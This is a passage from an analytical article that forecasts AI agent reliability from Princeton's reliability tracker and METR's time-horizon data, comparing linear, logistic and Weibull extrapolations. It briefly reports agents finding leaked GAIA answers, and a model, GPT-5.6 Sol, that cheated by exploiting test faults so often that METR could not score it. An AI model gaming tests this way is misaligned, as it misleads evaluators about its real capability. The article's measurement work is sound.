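Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. More accurate agents also tend to score lower on GAIA discrimination. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the three most accurate agents average 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the seven that get fewer than 35% of the tasks right. A newer agent's confidence may therefore be a better guide to its overall success rate but a worse guide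 to which answers need checking. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, since high confidence is appropriate for a correct answer even when the key marks it as wrong.

The largest improvement was in safety, which here means following rules such as verifying a customer's identity. An AI judge found at least one violation in 64% of tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the figure was 5%. The overall reliability score, which has improved slowly, excludes safety because averaging it with other scores could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

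### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website the team updates, gives scores for individual models. The table compares two OpenAI models released four months apart. The τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
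|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled while consistency barely changed. About four fifths of the rise in overall reliability came from robustness, mainly from better handling of tool faults. GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its accuracy when tools failed, and GPT-5.5 lost none. This improvement is useful, but OpenAI can't repeat it in the next model because the fault score is already at its maximum.

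The tracker nevertheless describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. That predecessor is presumably GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning, which the team tested as a separate model. As with o1 and GPT-4o, whether there is a trend depends on which model is treated as the predecessor.

### Slopes and correlations

In the first version of the tracker, which covered 14 models, release date had a correlation of 0.72 with overall reliability and 0.02 with consistency, according to AI Productivity's *Princeton's AI Agent Reliability Tracker Shows Accuracy Gains Don't Equal Reliability*. Consistency therefore showed almost no trend. The article also gives a slope of 0.06 per year for accuracy, but that number fits overall reliability much better, since accuracy was rising far faster.

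In the latest version, with 15 models, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92 when calculated from the published scores, and 0.76 on GAIA alone. More accurate agents are therefore usually more reliable, but an extra 10 points of accuracy goes with only about 0.026 more reliability. Accuracy correlates more strongly with predictability (0.93) than with consistency (0.54) or robustness (0.31).

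### A straight line to 100%

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan extend their own trend and find that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They offer this as one way they could be wrong to expect reliability to hold back the use of agents. But they don't think a straight line makes sense because, like Karpathy, they expect each extra nine of reliability to be about as hard as the one before.

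A score of 0.85 that rises by 0.05 per year reaches 1 in three years. These are round numbers, but AI Productivity gives a top score of 0.852 for the first version of the tracker, and its slope of 0.06 is close to 0.05. Write $u$ for unreliability, which is 1 minus the score. On the straight line,

$$u(t) = 0.15 - 0.05t,$$

with $t$ in years. If each tenfold cut in unreliability takes the same time, and the trend starts with the same score and slope, then

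$$u(t) = 0.15\,e^{-t/3}.$$

| Reliability score | Straight line | Equal time per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.95 | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.99 | 2.8 years | 8.1 years |
| 0.999 | 2.98 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 3.0 years | never |

On the straight-line forecast, going from 0.90 to 0.99 takes 1.8 years, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about two months. It is hard to see why the last failures would disappear so quickly. If each additional nine takes the same time, each of those steps takes 6.9 years. But after one year the two forecasts are 0.900 and 0.893, and tests with 165 and 26 tasks could not reliably detect that difference. The three-year estimate also depends on averaging the two tests. Reliability rose more slowly on GAIA, and at a hypothetical 0.03 per year the straight line would take five years from the same starting score.

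The straight-line projection also fails when we look at the components of overall reliability. The tracker's leading agent scores 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness. If consistency stayed the same and the other two became perfect, overall reliability would reach only 0.94. Perfecting robustness would contribute just 0.02 of that gain. Consistency showed no trend in the first version of the tracker, so it would have to start improving quickly for the overall score to reach 1.

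An agent could get a perfect score of 1 and still fail 30% of its tasks, if it always failed the same ones in the same way, predicted with certainty which ones it would fail, and was unaffected by rewording and faults. Rabanser and colleagues think that reliability will stop being a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They don't think agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

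### How independent of accuracy are the metrics?

The team designed its metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically mean higher reliability, which makes it less surprising that reliability lags. Reliability scores also have less room to rise. The tracker's least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right but still scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate gets 80.0% right and scores 0.85. Between these two agents, the error rate falls by 76% and unreliability (1 minus the reliability score) falls by about half. Reliability still improves more slowly by this measure, but the gap is much narrower than in the raw scores.

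The predictability score, however, does depend on accuracy. Suppose an agent always says it is 90% sure, whatever the task. With accuracy $a$, its Brier-based score is

$$1 - 0.01a - 0.81(1-a) = 0.19 + 0.8a.$$

On τ-bench, this formula gives 0.35 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.83 for GPT-5.5, close to their actual scores of 0.38, 0.69 and 0.84. All three models therefore score about as well as an agent whose confidence is unrelated to which tasks it failed, and much of the improvement in predictability could come from accuracy alone. Rabanser and colleagues also found that most models' confidence on τ-bench was no better than chance at picking out correct answers. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.2 scores 0.78 while the formula gives 0.46, so its confidence was informative there.

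Without the predictability score, the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench would be about 0.04 instead of 0.08. The moderate gains on τ-bench may therefore partly reflect accuracy being measured a second time, which strengthens the team's view that reliability is improving slowly.

Outcome consistency is biased in the other direction, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Claude 3 Haiku gets 12.9% of GAIA right and scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, as high as any agent on the list. GPT-5.5 gets 62.8% right and scores 0.60. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't score below 0.55, whereas one with 62.8% could score as low as 0.07. As agents go from failing nearly everything to solving half the tasks, their consistency may well fall, but it must rise again as accuracy approaches 100%. A flat trend so far is therefore weak evidence that consistency will stay flat.

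Rabanser and colleagues address the related objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Until they reach it, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as agents A and C above. This is a good reason to measure consistency separately, but it doesn't show that consistency will keep lagging as accuracy approaches 100%.

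### Weights, test errors and the choice of models

The equal weights are also a choice, and they can produce strange rankings. One agent answers only 25.7% of GAIA questions correctly but has an overall reliability of 0.82, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.79, mostly because it is more consistent. The weights within the consistency score matter less. Counting its four metrics equally, instead of first averaging the two that concern the agent's actions, would change no agent's overall reliability on GAIA by more than about 0.01.

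Rabanser and colleagues say users should choose weights to suit their purpose. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless. They also chose their metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. This guards against picking metrics to fit the results, but a forecaster still has to decide which metrics to extrapolate.

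Errors in the tests had a larger effect. In a February version of the tracker, Princeton's *Agent* page for o1 gives three sets of scores, two of which appear to be for τ-bench with and without the faulty tasks. Removing those tasks raised o1's accuracy from 49.6% to 72.3%, but its reliability only from 0.76 to 0.80. Most of the reliability gain came from predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A forecaster who compared an old model's accuracy on all 50 tasks with a new model's accuracy on the 26 good ones would see a gain of more than 20 points caused only by the change in tasks.

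The problem with GAIA was that agents could find the answers. Each task's input folder also contained the correct answer, some file paths revealed the name of the test, and agents often went straight to websites that had copied the answer list. The team blocked these routes for the final version. It also fixed faults that had caused agents to fail, such as a missing component needed for every task with a certain kind of spreadsheet. GAIA scores from before and after these changes shouldn't be combined in one trend line.

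The formula for outcome consistency also changed. The original scored a task zero unless all five results matched, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Agent B in the example would have scored 0.60 under it instead of 0.74. The blog post reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, whereas the tracker's averages now range from 0.55 to 0.87. The correction probably accounts for much of that difference. The new formula somewhat overstates consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average 0.20 over five attempts instead of zero.

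Fifteen models is also a small sample for measuring a trend over time. Three of the five models from 2024 were small and cheap, compared with two of the ten released since. This change in the mix exaggerates the rise in accuracy and may hide an improvement in consistency, since small models tend to be relatively consistent. Comparing each model with its own predecessor would avoid this problem, but the study has few such pairs.

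The team also used only one software setup for each test, and a different setup might give different results. Turning off randomness could make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

Results for newer models haven't changed the overall picture. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and May 2026. According to the tracker, all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability rose much less. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was no more reliable than its predecessor. In late November 2026, the tracker included no models released after May, so it couldn't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 had changed the trend. The straight line rises by 0.05 per year, or only about 0.02 between the end of 2025 and May 2026, which is too little to tell whether the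 forecast is accurate so far.

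## Long tasks at 50%, 80% and 99% success

METR's time horizons have a longer record than the Princeton scores, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. People have been making and scoring forecasts from them since 2025. A forecaster can also choose the success rate, because a single curve gives the length of task a model completes 50%, 80% or 99% of the time.

### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

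METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it used researchers' estimates instead. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

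$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A model with a 50% horizon of an hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes if $\beta$ is 1, but only 6 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.6.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The 50% describes success across tasks of about that length, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, according to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

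Horizons also depend heavily on the type of task. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. It also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### How the 2025 trend held up

Between GPT-2 and OpenAI's o3, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled almost as fast, every 204 days.

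The table below compares those two trends with results from later models. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Time is counted in whole months. The results are METR's, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50%: forecast | Result | 80%: forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 h | 4.9 h | 38 min | 49 min |
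| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.7 h | 5.9 h | 42 min | 66 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.3 h | 6.4 h | 52 min | 90 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.3 h | 12.0 h | 52 min | 70 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.7 h | 5.7 h | 58 min | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 4.1 h | 17.4 h | 64 min | 186 min |

The forecasts were too low in 11 of 12 cases. The typical result was 2.4 times the forecast at 50% success and 1.5 times at 80%, so the trend was more accurate at 80%. Some of the apparent gain at 80% isn't real, because the starting value was measured on an earlier set of tasks and calculated with a fitting mistake that made 80% horizons too short. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026.

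GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison because METR first scored it on the old tasks. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with the 109 predicted by the trend. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, slightly below the predicted 28. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reaching their 50% horizons one to three months earlier than a seven-month doubling time would predict.

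A forecaster could have done better by using a shorter history. Kwa and colleagues also reported a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 alone. If a forecaster had extended that pace, the typical result would have been 1.4 times the forecast at 50% success and 0.9 times the forecast at 80%. Longer histories gave better forecasts in the cost data that Farmer and Lafond studied, but here the rate of progress had changed. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a possible acceleration, but they had only a year of data to support it.

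METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Much of the change came from rescoring old models, which cut the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR's current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

### Forecasts that expected something else

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast that 80% horizons would grow faster than exponentially. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own work, found that the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its model. But the graph originally shown to readers contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed. A commenter on tdo's post read the graph as predicting an 80% horizon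 of 4 hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5.2 reached 66 minutes that December.

The end of 2026 will be a harder test of the central trajectory, which has an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, at that point. Extending Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours at one doubling every 129 days gives about 12 hours by then. A faster-than-exponential curve can stay close to a plain exponential for a year and then differ from it tenfold a year later.

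Other forecasters erred in both directions. The LessWrong user ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. Growth also did not slow after June 2025, where Ge and colleagues' S-curve had placed its inflection point.

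### Where the tasks run out

The newest models' horizons are also the least certain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on this set. Mythos Preview's 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, METR timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest.

Near that limit, better performance on short tasks can lower the fitted 50% horizon. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The model's real failures on these easy tasks had flattened the curve, which lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% one.

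OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often by exploiting faults in the tests that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. The horizon would be about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

These choices affect the horizons more than the pace of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Future growth is uncertain even when the past pace is well measured. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four trend models fit the data equally well but give very different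 forecasts.

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new task set with longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes only about two more doublings, so at the current pace models would reach it during 2027.

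The new set also includes tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI tests. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast based on software tasks with clear right answers may therefore be of little use for predicting how well models do such work.

### A constant risk of failure

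Many users need a success rate far above 80%. To estimate the horizon at 99%, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay, and it makes the 50% horizon $h$ a half-life:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad \frac{t_p}{h} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

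Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. We would expect this if a long task is a sequence of steps and one bad step ruins the whole task.

The 50% horizon is then 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon and 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length $\log_2 69 = 6.1$ doublings after the 50% horizon does.

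Ord thought the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. But it predicts that a model's 50% horizon will be about 3 times as long as its 80% horizon, and for the six models in the forecast table it is 4 to 10 times as long. METR's fitting method could account for some of the difference. Reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both maximum changes to Opus 4.6 would lower its ratio from 10 to 3.3.

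### A risk that falls as the task goes on

Hamilton (2026) let the risk change during a task by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use for the lifetimes of machines and patients:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}, \qquad \frac{t_p}{h} = \left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}.$$

The scale $s$ sets how long the agent typically lasts before failing. The shape $k$ determines whether its risk of failure rises ($k>1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or falls ($k<1$) as it progresses through the task. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Larger models had a lower risk overall, but their $k$ was no closer to the human value.

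If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one whose risk of failure falls faster during a task does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones. More of its failures come near the start, so it needs a much shorter task to reach 99% success. The next table compares a constant hazard with a Weibull curve of shape 0.7 and converts the lags to calendar time using METR's doubling time of 129 days (4.2 months).

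| Success rate | Constant hazard: share of 50% horizon | Lag behind 50% | Weibull: share of 50% horizon | Lag behind 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1.6 doublings, 7 months | 1/5 | 2.3 doublings, 10 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 doublings, 12 months | 1/15 | 3.9 doublings, 16 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 doublings, 26 months | 1/420 | 8.7 doublings, 37 months |
| 99.9% | 1/690 | 9.4 doublings, 40 months | 1/11,000 | 13.5 doublings, 57 months |

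At the 207 days of the original trend, the 99% lags would be 42 and 59 months.

Suppose a firm wants to hand over one-hour tasks once a model can do 99% of them. Under a constant hazard, it needs a model with a 50% horizon of 69 hours. Extending Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours at 129 days per doubling reaches that level around the end of 2026. Under the Weibull curve, the firm needs a 50% horizon of about 420 hours, which the same trend reaches around December 2027. If the firm planned for the first date and the second was right, it would wait about a year longer than planned.

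In February 2026, Ord accepted Hamilton's result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant hazard rate, mainly because every model's Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1. But METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, and Hamilton's comparison favoured the logistic for seven models and the Weibull for seven. Ord calculated that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

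### Does the risk really fall?

A falling curve of this kind can appear even if the risk never falls within any single task. Suppose a model's risk of failure is constant within each task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Overall, the model succeeds at 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, 47% success at one hour would fall to 22% at two hours. By the one-hour mark, the model has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so its remaining successes are almost all on easy ones, where the risk is low.

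Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves can't separate these explanations. A Weibull fit with a shape of 0.7 shows only that the shape within a task is at least 0.7, assuming that task difficulty varies in the same way at every length. The risk of failure within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. There is good evidence that tasks differ a lot, as Zhao notes that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

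Repeated runs could separate the explanations, but only if the first half hour of a long task is as hard as a complete half-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. Most of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. This is one artificial task, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed an even larger drop on longer chains.

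In the invented example, a constant hazard gives the model a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes on easy tasks and 9 seconds on hard ones. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart can safely delegate much longer easy tasks than they could if they relied on an average over both.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR publishes horizons only at 50% and 80%. Any 99% figure comes from extending a fitted curve into a region with little data, so it depends on the choice of curve. The last column uses METR's formula, with $\beta$ calculated from each model's 50% and 80% horizons.

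| Model | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.6 min | 54 s | 3.1 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 min | 1.7 min | 19 s |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15 min | 2.5 min | 3.4 min |

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but on METR's curves its 99% horizon is a tenth of Gemini's. The order reverses entirely because the two models' curves have different slopes, which METR can estimate only roughly. In METR's checks, predictions for unseen tasks were best when every model had the same slope. With equal slopes, Opus 4.6 would have the longer horizon at every success rate.

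Several of these values also fall in a range where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, whereas difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A model that reaches 99% on three-minute tasks might therefore need only a small improvement to reach it on half-hour tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger improvement. The lags in months are based on the assumption that all doublings are equally hard, so they could be too long for some task lengths and too short for others.

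Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Establishing a 99% success rate at just one task length would take about 300 independent attempts without a failure, and METR has only 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. The tasks would also need to be nearly free of defects. If 2% of them were impossible to complete, no model could score above 98%, and this error floor would leave every model without a 99% horizon.

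METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If that is right, the same doubling time applies at 99%, but a forecaster still needs a starting value for the 99% horizon. Choosing between the logistic and Weibull curves would require data on very rare failures, which Hamilton estimates could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to collect.
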